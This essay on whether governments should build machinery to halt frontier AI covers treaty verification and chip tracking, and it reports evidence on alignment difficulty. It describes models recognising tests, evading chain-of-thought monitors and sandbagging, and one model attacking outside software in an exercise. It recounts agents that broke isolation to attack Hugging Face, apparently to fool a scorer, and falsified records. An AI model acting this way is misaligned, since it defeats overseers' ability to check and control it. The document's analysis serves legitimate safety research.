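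On the starting numbers, someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that alignment is hard should build the halting machinery if mistaken halts are rare and refuse if they are common. Two people can therefore agree about how hard alignment is but disagree about the machinery, because only one of them trusts governments to use it well. Opponents of pause regulation expect many mistakes, arguing that governments have usually blocked disruptive technologies outright rather than delaying them until they were safe.

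A body that halts AI development successfully in more hard worlds will probably also halt it by mistake in more easy ones. If it waits for overwhelming evidence, it will make few mistakes but act too late in many hard worlds. With the invented numbers, a cautious body that succeeds in 10% of hard worlds and errs in 10% of easy ones needs *p* above 20%, while one that halts more readily, succeeding in 30% and erring in 50%, needs *p* above 26%. It is therefore hard to satisfy both critics who want very few false alarms and supporters who want a reliable halt.

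The loss from a mistaken halt depends on whose lives count. If only living people matter, a loss of 0.05 corresponds to a delay of about two years at Bostrom's death rate, or seven years at today's. If future generations matter as much as living people, a few years' delay loses almost nothing, and the danger is a halt that never ends. A halt with a 5% chance of becoming permanent would again mean a loss of about 0.05. Someone with this view should care more about how reliably governments would let development restart than about how soon they can stop it.

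### Replies from people who want the machinery

During a halt on frontier development, companies could still run existing models and find new uses for them, even if governments required chips that could run models but not train them. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, similarly argue that a temporary limit on automating AI research need not slow innovation overall, because people and computing power could move to spreading AI through the economy and to defences against its misuse. These options considerably reduce what a mistaken halt would sacrifice, but they can't replace what only a superintelligence could do, which accounts for nearly all the benefit in Bostrom's calculation.

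Supporters also say that much of the machinery would be useful even if alignment is easy. Fist and Khan recommend "low-regret" preparations, meaning policies with little downside if the risks prove overblown. They want the US government to see more of how companies automate AI research, employ people who understand it, support verification technology, prepare for cyberattacks and biological attacks, and keep open the option of international cooperation. A government would want several of these anyway, so only part of their cost should be counted as a cost of being able to halt. But extra uses will not reassure someone who fears concentrated power, because a chip register that police or tax authorities also find convenient would be harder to abolish once the original reason for it had gone.

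The remaining reply is that waiting could do more harm than building the machinery now. Monitoring systems take time to install, and *Radical Optionality* argues that the institutions needed to govern transformative AI will take years to build. Fist and Khan think public pressure after a sudden jump in AI capability could lead unprepared governments to adopt ill-considered or draconian rules, and they give the example of a recently proposed ban on AI data centres. Such a ban would slow research, but it would also deprive the economy of computing power. If they are right, opposing the machinery would not prevent mistaken halts and might make them cruder.

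With the invented numbers, waiting to build the halting machinery is better if governments are likely to misuse it. If the probability of a hard world is 20% and governments would halt by mistake in 10% of easy worlds, building now is worth 0.010. A government that builds only when it has evidence that is never wrong avoids every mistaken halt, but if that evidence comes early enough in only half of hard worlds, waiting is worth 0.0074. If governments with the machinery would misuse it in half of easy worlds, building now loses 0.006 and waiting is clearly better.

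In this example waiting also saves most of the cost of the machinery, but that cost was already tiny. The main advantage of waiting is that governments cannot misuse what they have not built, so rules that make misuse less likely weaken the case for waiting. Legislators could make a halt lapse after a fixed period unless they vote to renew it. The officials in Bostrom's comparison would then have to act to stay out of the water. But a single lost vote could also end a halt that was needed because alignment is hard.

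## Whether a halt can be built and kept

A halt protects people only if governments can find the computers, stop dangerous training and keep it stopped for years. MIRI's Technical Governance Team has a detailed plan for how governments could do this, and its members have also written about how the plan could fail.

### How MIRI's agreement would work

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would create a coalition led by the United States and China, each of which would monitor the other through inspections and its own intelligence services. Other countries would join to gain security and access to AI, or to avoid sanctions.

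The central rule limits how much arithmetic a developer may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as multiplying two numbers. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need permission and inspectors would watch the run. Smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so companies could not legally repeat training runs they have already done, though people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms keep getting more capability out of the same amount of computing.

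Inspectors can enforce a halt only if they know where the chips are. Governments would look for existing chips using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, spying and surprise inspections. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored data centre.

On a rough calculation, the 16-chip rule makes small hidden clusters a slow way to cheat, but inspectors would have to watch a large site constantly. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it manages half of that in practice, 16 of them need about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and four years to reach 10²⁴, while a data centre with 100,000 could pass 10²⁴ in under six hours.

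New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and that three firms make the fast memory AI chips need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could stop production at any factory whose output they could not trace. Nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because such factories are too large and complex.

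Inspectors in the monitored data centres would have to tell training from inference. They would start with physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant features built into the chips might let them catch forbidden training while seeing less of a company's business. The treaty would also ban some AI research.

If a country broke the treaty, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its project, possibly with military force in the most extreme cases. Scher and colleagues admit that a secret project might still evade enforcement. World leaders could then have to choose between waiting for someone else to build superintelligence and abandoning the treaty to build their own.

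The longer a cheater needs to build something dangerous, the more warning the others get. *AI breakout time*, a proposal on the LessWrong forum, bases the design of a pause on this interval, as negotiators did in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The higher the capability level at which a pause begins, the sooner a cheater can reach the next dangerous level. Destroying the existing chips and closing the factories might stretch the interval to a decade or more, according to Scher and colleagues, but people would lose the use of existing AI. Their plan keeps the chips and relies on inspection, which gets riskier if the number of chips keeps growing, as it does in Gan's model of a pause between two countries.

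### What exists and what governments would have to build

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rated 35 measures that a halt might use. Fifteen face no technological obstacle, 12 need significant work, and eight lack a working prototype.

Governments could already track chip shipments, inspect data centres, close chip factories and check by satellite that they stay closed. Most of the tools they lack would restrict chips without switching them off or putting inspectors beside them. No prototype exists for chips that reliably report their own location, for hardware or software that enforces limits on use, or for AI auditors that look for violations and keep everything else private. Moving the world's AI chips into declared data centres falls between what governments can already do and what has no prototype.

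Governments could carry out a crude halt now. In the worst case, they could cut the power to the chips and let inspectors from a rival country confirm it. Every business that relies on AI would lose it, so few governments would order such a halt except in an emergency. The tools that have not yet been built would reduce this disruption enough for governments to keep a halt in place.

Barnett and colleagues also describe a simpler measure, in which governments would stop production of new AI chips and would not need to inspect what chips do. Rivals could easily verify this from outside, and the authors think it might delay dangerous AI by decades if it came before the necessary chips existed. In 2025 they expected the world's AI computing power to grow tenfold within two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so this option becomes less useful every year.

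A more intrusive proposal, described in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, would give American and Chinese inspectors broad physical access to AI developers and read-only access to their messages, code and computing records. The companies already run the monitoring systems, so inspections would not have to wait for new chips. This access could support fine-grained rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research unaided. The drawback is that each country's best companies would open their work to the other's officials.

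### Policing research

Better algorithms would weaken the training limit, just as they shorten any halt in Carlsmith's account. Scher and colleagues cite a rate close to his, at which the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty begins would need only 10²² a little over four years later, and anyone could train it without permission. Some estimates put progress as high as a factor of 60 a year, which would shorten the four years to less than 14 months. A single invention can also speed up progress without warning, as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, did when it brought gains worth about two years of ordinary progress.

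MIRI therefore wants governments to forbid research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps people evade the limits. Its team says such a ban would normally be a bad idea but is necessary in this situation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) lists 28 methods countries could use to check that others were obeying.

Eight methods are for finding secret projects, and the most promising are old ones, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could also offer asylum to informants' families. Twelve methods apply to declared organisations such as OpenAI. AI tools could read all of a company's code and report only violations, and auditors could work in its offices, as inspectors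 do at every American nuclear power plant. Three more methods would keep dangerous models and techniques from spreading.

The remaining five concern registered chips, and one of them partly makes up for failures in the others. Inspectors would review training runs on the large monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might invent a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but inspectors would detect it if the team used it at full scale on a monitored cluster.

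A halt's weak point is that research needs so little equipment. About half the innovations behind two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing than eight H100s provide. MIRI's treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. He thinks researchers would need larger, more easily detected experiments to push the frontier, because many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale.

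Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, and most would probably stop if it became a crime. Scher guesses that effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, cutting effort to a tenth would stretch the four years in the earlier calculation to about 42, and the 14 months to about 11 years. These figures probably overstate the delay, because a small group can pick the best ideas and progress would then fall by less than effort. Even so, an imperfect ban could make a halt last much longer.

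The small number of experts makes a halt easier to enforce only while people do the research. Once AI systems can do it, a secret project needs only chips and a copy of the right model, and Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem. He also warns that governments could use the same enforcement methods for political repression. Some of the precedents are weak. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets countries demand short-notice inspections anywhere in another member state, but none has ever done so.

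*Is a pause enforceable?*, which summarises *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that any agreement may have a breakdown point, a size below which governments can no longer catch a forbidden training run. *How to Catch a GPU* gives a more hopeful account of tracking chips. Stealing enough chips for a forbidden run gets easier as the number needed falls, but the paper finds no particular cluster size at which tracking stops working. Both can be true, since tracking weakens gradually while inspectors become unable to tell what the smallest clusters are being used for.

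### How governments could lose the option

The capacity to halt AI development can disappear before anyone uses it. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) describes 15 ways this could happen and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| What happens | How it weakens a halt | Reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments lose track of existing chips** | Smugglers, stockpilers and military sites hide enough for a forbidden training run | Difficult |
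| **Governments lose track of new chips** | More countries learn to make them | Difficult |
| **Operators fool the monitors** | Inspectors must demand full access or switch chips off | Possible |
| **Distributed training improves** | Developers join small permitted clusters into one large run | Difficult |
| **Algorithms improve** | Dangerous models fit under the training limit | Almost impossible |
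| **A new kind of AI appears** | Capability no longer depends on large training runs | Almost impossible |
| **Research bans fail** | Researchers move abroad or join classified projects | Difficult |
| **Someone trains a dangerous model** | Inspectors must police inference as well as training | Almost impossible |
| **Its weights get out** | Anyone with a few chips can run it | Almost impossible |
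| **An AI system spreads by itself** | It copies itself to new servers and evades shutdown | Almost impossible |
| **Society comes to depend on AI** | Voters and businesses resist restraint | Difficult |
| **AI companies gain influence** | They lobby against restraint | Possible |
| **Countries refuse inspection** | Nobody can trust anyone else to comply | Possible |
| **Nobody punishes violations** | Countries expect to get away with cheating | Possible |
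| **World politics changes** | More countries develop AI, or the United States and China go to war | Difficult |

A halt has to come before anyone trains the model. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once it exists, its owner cannot prove to a rival that every copy is gone, because the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips. Barnett expects no clear signal before training, since developers do not know what a system will be able to do until they have trained it.

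He concludes that governments should prepare now by tracking existing chips, keeping chip-making concentrated, developing monitoring tools, learning what AI companies can do, and talking to each other, above all the United States and China. None of this stops any research. Fist, Khan and colleagues similarly argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that their preferred way of slowing AI would be impossible without the preparation their low-regret measures provide.

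Barnett's argument is strong on chips but weaker on politics. A government that starts tracking chips today will find more of them than one that starts in 2030. But his advice to steer small buyers towards renting computing power, so that the chips stay in a few large sites, would also strengthen the cloud companies that own those sites. People who fear concentrated power would see that as a drawback, even if the policy costs little.

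His definition of a dangerous model is broad enough to include any system that can substantially help to develop a catastrophic successor. AI already accounts for much of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. If that counts as substantial help, part of the window has already closed, and a halt that began tomorrow would need some control over inference from the start.

The argument also affects whether to build now or wait for evidence. The earlier calculation, which used invented numbers, assumed that a government that waited could still build the machinery in time in half of hard worlds. If it could do so in only a tenth, waiting would lose about four-fifths of its value. Waiting would still be better than building now if governments misused the machinery in half of easy worlds. A shrinking chance to build the machinery later should therefore be a much stronger reason to build now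 for people who trust governments with this power than for people who don't.

### Putting the pause in the chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on what they call a hardwired pause. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it in an interview with the magazine Nautilus. Under the proposal, chip makers would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and switch to chips that can only run existing models. The new chips would restrict operations required for training. They could also refuse to run any model that had not met safety standards.

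Meanwhile, governments would register the existing chips, check that nobody was training with them, and retire them as the new ones arrived. MIRI's treaty would require inspectors to watch powerful chips for as long as the halt lasts, but under the hardwired pause the number of chips that need watching would shrink every year. In an opinion article for Mint, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen suggest keeping some training-capable chips in internationally governed reserves for open scientific work.

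A version of inference-only hardware exists. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes a chip from the Toronto start-up Taalas with a small language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, etched permanently into it. Taalas claims it produces text 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200 while drawing about 200 watts, but no independent tests had confirmed this when the article appeared. Frontier models are far larger than Llama 3.1 8B. Chips with a fixed model sell poorly while better models keep appearing, but a pause on new models would remove that disadvantage. Barnett and colleagues put inference-only hardware in their middle category, meaning it needs significant work.

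The case that a halt could be enforced rests on how few companies chip-making depends on. ASML relies on one German firm, Zeiss, for its mirrors, and shipping one of ASML's most advanced machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. The high-purity quartz that chip-making needs comes from a handful of places. Fithian adds that chips leave long paper trails, because a business that buys $10 million of equipment has a strong reason to declare it for tax relief.

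He also thinks frontier training is too large to hide. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips at one data centre for perhaps four to six months. Anyone secretly training a model during a halt would have to run that many chips while convincing everybody that the chips were serving customers. According to Fithian, China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

The proposed pause would last about ten years. According to the article in *Mint*, it could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. The pace of these efficiency gains is the most important factor. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling to a third of its previous level each year, a run on the scale of Astra's would need fewer than two chips after ten years. If progress slowed to a tenth of that pace, the same run would need about 33,000 chips, which inspectors could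 still find. A shortage of training chips would slow progress, because researchers need them for experiments. But many useful experiments are small, so the pause would probably also need a ban on some research, and compliance would be hard to check.

The chips would also do nothing about models that are already dangerous when the pause begins. Companies could run those models faster and more cheaply each year, and the models could still do research, so the pause's success would depend on which of them governments approved.

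Eichengreen and his co-authors raise other difficulties. Governments might lose patience, or miss too many existing chips in their census. The companies that own the approved models could become protected monopolies unless regulators controlled them. The researchers also studied only a case in which the United States and China both want to pause and each needs proof that the other is pausing. Their plan doesn't explain how the two governments would come to want a pause.

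### If the United States slowed alone

American politicians often object to slowing down on the grounds that China would not. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, tried to estimate what would happen. It starts with the research group Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch counts from public release, but American developers often keep their best models to themselves for months, so the real lead may be about two months longer, according to the article.

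Some of China's progress depends on following the United States. Chinese companies train models on the answers of stronger American ones, a technique called distillation, and copy methods that American companies have already paid to test. The article estimates the effect using the Institute for Progress's comparison of computing power. The top American developers have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. The article adds this to the observed gap for its headline estimate that China is six or seven months behind now and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow.

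Evidence on distillation is scarce, so the second figure is much less certain. Developers have also begun to hide their models' reasoning from customers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around the safeguards. They can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes.

On these estimates, slowing down would shrink the lead less than people fear. A factor of sixteen in compute is four doublings, so a 13-month lead works out to about three months per doubling. If American developers gave up half the compute they use for frontier work, they would lose roughly three months. If they kept building but held new models back for six extra months, Chinese companies would have older models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. The article concludes that the United States could regulate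 without waiting for an agreement.

But if American companies stopped advancing the frontier completely, Chinese companies could keep learning from it until they caught up, which the same figures suggest would take between seven and 14 months. Scher and colleagues estimate about six months. They think a joint American and Chinese halt without enforcement elsewhere would also fail, probably within a couple of years, because the next closest country would catch up.

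A halt by one country could still be useful as a first step. The AI Futures Project suggests that the US government begin with a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. A simple way to enforce the ban would be to require companies to use all their computing power for inference. That might give researchers most of a year, but if alignment is hard, the extra time would help little unless it led to an agreement.

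### The politics in December 2026

The American and Chinese governments have both refused to slow AI through regulation, according to a November article in Nautilus. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September because he feared losing ground to China.

The White House has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses an economic model to predict that the accord will not slow the race, because it does not limit how much computing power each company puts into research. In the model, a catastrophe at one company destroys what every company has at stake, while a company that arrives early wins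 a larger share of the market. Each company therefore takes more risk than the companies would choose if they decided together.

American policy has not been consistently competitive either. The government has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) takes as a sign that Washington is not simply racing. The sales could also shrink the American lead and increase the number of chips that inspectors would have to find to enforce a halt.

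Washington and Beijing agreed in September to hold a dialogue on superintelligence. China's top diplomat said in mid-2026 that Beijing was speeding up work on a global AI cooperation organisation, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. Neither step commits anyone to restraint, but talks could prepare the way for verification. Barnett suggests that the two countries begin by exchanging the locations of their large data centres.

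The Congress elected in November takes office in January 2027. It could pass rules for American companies, but would need two-thirds majorities in both houses to override a presidential veto. A formal treaty would need the president's agreement and two-thirds of the Senate. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, is more hopeful about domestic rules than international ones, though fairly pessimistic about both.

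Financial commitments also make restraint harder. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026. Investors who pay for that much equipment expect better models. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that rivalry between states is destroying the political conditions for even a limited, verified slowdown.

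In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites despite deep distrust, which gives some reason to hope that a halt to AI development is possible. But chips are harder to count than missiles, and companies would lose customers if they stopped developing AI.

Public opinion has moved faster than policy. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a discussion recorded in September, the writer Jasmine Sun described how anger about data centres had merged with fear of uncontrolled AI after OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, uniting people on the left and right who had little else in common. Holliday thinks that a cyberattack on critical infrastructure could quickly change what policymakers consider reasonable. If that happened before anyone had built better monitoring tools, governments would have to rely on the halt they can already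 carry out, which means switching off the chips and cutting off their users.

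## Whether anyone would know that alignment is hard

A government that can halt AI development but is holding that power in reserve needs a reason to use it before somebody trains a system that nobody can control. If hard alignment looks just like easy alignment until then, the government will not use its power. Much of the disagreement over hedges is about how likely this is. Research therefore has a second use, because researchers who never solve alignment might still be able to show that it is hard.

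A sign that alignment is hard is useful only if it is more likely to appear when alignment is hard than when it is easy. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that alignment is hard and would order a halt only at 80%. It would need evidence 16 times likelier if alignment is hard than if it is easy. With the same threshold, a government that started at 60% would need evidence less than three times likelier, and one that started at 5% would need evidence 76 times likelier. The same event can therefore persuade one reasonable observer to stop but not another.

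### Measuring the difficulty without solving the problem

It may be easier to find out how hard alignment is than to solve it. People who expect it to be hard argue, for example, that good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations, or that systems may learn to deceive their developers. Researchers can turn these arguments into predictions about systems much less capable than people. They can also train a small system to deceive and see whether the usual methods stop it from deceiving. If alignment is extremely hard, such failures might even be easier to produce.

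One proposed measure is the "alignment tax", which is the time people would take to build AGI if they waited until they were more than 95% confident it was safe, divided by the time they will take on the current course. A tax of 1 means that safety adds no time. The large developers seem to be planning for a tax of about 1.1 to 1.5, while many researchers at MIRI would say 2 or much more. If AGI were five years away on the current course, a tax of 2 would mean five extra years, about as long as the pause in Plan A.

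Researchers could also gauge how hard alignment is by how fast they solve the easier problems. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* guesses that the work is 10–20% done and moving too slowly to finish in time, and recommends more than doubling the field's growth rate. But progress on easy problems predicts little if the hard ones all depend on one missing idea.

MIRI replies that the decisive failures may appear only in systems too capable to correct. Deception could cause this, but a method could also fail late without it. For example, training on people's judgments might work up to human-level capability and fail just above it.

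Well-behaved weak systems cannot prove that alignment is easy, but a failure that nobody can remove from a weak system is evidence that it is hard. Christiano expects the eventual failures to be of a familiar kind, which is a reason to look for them now. If MIRI is right that the worst failures give no earlier sign, keeping the capacity to halt in reserve is of very little use, and governments would have to halt development based on argument alone.

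### Models that recognise tests

Models such as GPT-6 Astra write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Testers can search it for remarks that a situation looks like a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replaying 54,218 coding tasks that the company's employees had previously given to AI models, with another AI system simulating the tools' responses. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

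The rate was much higher in tests meant to tempt a model to deceive people or sabotage their work. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, ran six of these tests on Astra over three days. At a high reasoning setting, Astra wrote that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for an older model, GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

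Clean test results are weaker evidence of alignment the more often a misaligned model recognises tests. Suppose, for illustration, that an aligned model never misbehaves, while a misaligned one behaves well whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves in a tenth of the others. If the misaligned model recognises half of its tests, the aligned model is about 170 times as likely to produce 100 clean results. If the misaligned model recognises 90%, the ratio falls below three, and if it recognises all of them, the results can't distinguish the two models. Tests can therefore still be useful at a recognition rate of 50%, as long as the tests the model recognises are not precisely those that resemble a real opportunity to do harm. Testers can't easily check this, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

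An honest and attentive model would also notice an artificial situation, so test-awareness is not itself a sign of misalignment. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had voiced suspicion of being tested, it reports that Astra still received 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor. This is modest evidence that the improvement was real, though it covers only ordinary coding work.

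A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make bad results harder to interpret. UK AISI gave Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to its findings in OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade its use more explicitly. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, the result is much less alarming. But UK AISI notes that models from other developers have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their permissions.

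A clearer instruction nearly eliminated the behaviour, as one would hope if alignment were easy. The result is less reassuring because instructions don't always anticipate what a system might do, and if alignment were hard, the system would be better than its instructors at finding what they had missed.

### Written reasoning that reveals less

If models recognise tests, people can try to read their reasoning instead. To measure how well this works, OpenAI gives a model a task and asks a second AI system, the monitor, a question about what the model did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. OpenAI then checks the monitor's answer against the truth. A monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing.

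Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models ordinary exam questions and told them how to write their reasoning, for example in lowercase letters only. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long (tokens are words or parts of words), Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. When OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except a question it had to answer, Astra wrote about sunlight and a ceramic mug on a desk, then answered the question correctly.

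When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test, it could do so without being detected. In one experiment, it wrote much less when told that a monitor was reading its reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning needed for a difficult task inside unrelated text, so the danger may be limited to misbehaviour that takes little thought. Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than they had with its predecessor, and a sensitive monitor that saw everything caught nearly all the sabotage OpenAI had asked for.

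These results show that one of the main tools for detecting that alignment is hard is getting worse as models improve, and OpenAI does not know why. They do not show that Astra wants to hide anything. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly train Astra on how its reasoning looked. It has promised not to accept a decline beyond some limit without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations, but the system card does not specify the limit.

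OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor. Both can be true, but each new model like this would give outsiders better test scores and less reason to trust those scores. Forkast reports that the researchers Tomek Korbak and Marcus Williams were deeply concerned about the decline in monitorability, and that Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, warned that future designs with more hidden computation could make reasoning impossible to monitor.

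### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

The strongest evidence of 2026 came from an accident in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised themselves into teams. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

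OpenAI invited outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices, where they had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The investigators had to rely on AI systems to read most of the material, and they say these systems are often unreliable.

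They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents impossible tasks. The agents soon found a way to produce the correct answers anyway, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI had not built that check, so the agents could apparently have passed without attacking anyone.

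The agents' reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were inclined to help other agents. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. At least 20% of the agents whose records the investigators read were interested in falsifying those records, and about 7% did so in small trials. In every case the investigators saw, the agents wanted to deceive the scorer, not people.

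In judging how hard alignment is, the agents' motive matters more than the damage. Developers reward models for succeeding at tasks, and the agents pursued success in a way that OpenAI did not want, even though they could recognise that it was wrong. This closely matches Christiano's worry that very capable models will pursue whatever training rewards. It does not show that the agents had a lasting goal of gaining power, or that better training could not have prevented the behaviour.

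Wijk and colleagues did not examine the questions that would have helped most in judging whether alignment is hard, because the agreed scope of their investigation excluded them. These were whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, learn whether it emerged suddenly, and judge whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. This could take months, and the next model might arrive before the inquiry is finished.

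OpenAI has since produced some evidence about remedies. It gave models very difficult or impossible versions of the same kind of task and planted a decoy that they could attack in order to cheat. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs at the maximum reasoning setting, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI says it had not trained Astra on this situation, though it had penalised cheating elsewhere. An optimist can fairly count that as progress, but the same result might occur if alignment is hard and developers train away the failures they can see without changing the underlying goals. OpenAI itself warns that the result does not show how Astra would behave in other settings.

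### Careless operation or deep misalignment

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks the public drew the wrong lesson from the incident. In the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, she blames OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering practices that could have prevented it, and she considers talk of the models' intentions a convenient excuse. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) also uses the language of industrial accidents, in which failures are an ordinary product of complex systems.

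Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* instead calls the incident a textbook example of an AI system pursuing success in ways its creators did not intend. Poor isolation explains how the agents were able to attack Hugging Face, but not why hundreds of them chose to. It would also be equally likely whether alignment is easy or hard. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face, but it would also have hidden the evidence about the agents' motives.

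*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* quotes a more direct objection to the misalignment reading, from a commentator called vogel. He compares these evaluations to locking someone with a drinking problem inside a liquor store and then announcing that he is a violent drunk. He says models do not seek out such situations in ordinary use. If so, the incident is weak evidence of what they would do when left alone. It still matters for alignment, because a system given important work will sometimes face a task it cannot complete honestly.

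OpenAI took a middle position in its technical report. It named persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as one cause, along with reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the developer did not intend). It also called persistence valuable, and a developer cannot simply remove the trait because customers want agents that keep working when something goes wrong. Kai Chen, who runs OpenAI's alignment research team, said that the underlying problems were "not something you can solve overnight", according to NASCUS's *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

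OpenAI was slow to notice the sign. Agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was under way. According to *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, a week after the attack ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so outsiders could not have discovered the problem by testing its products.

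### Who changed their minds

Before the summer, some researchers were becoming more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job in December 2025 because he thought current strategies would be enough. A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

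Evan Hubinger's view was already harder to classify. Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current models were "pretty well aligned" but that he was still very worried about future ones. He thought the problem would be near the easy end of the scale if developers only had to train away easily detected misbehaviour. By that standard, the incident with the agents at Hugging Face is mixed evidence, because their behaviour was flagrant but OpenAI still took weeks to act on it.

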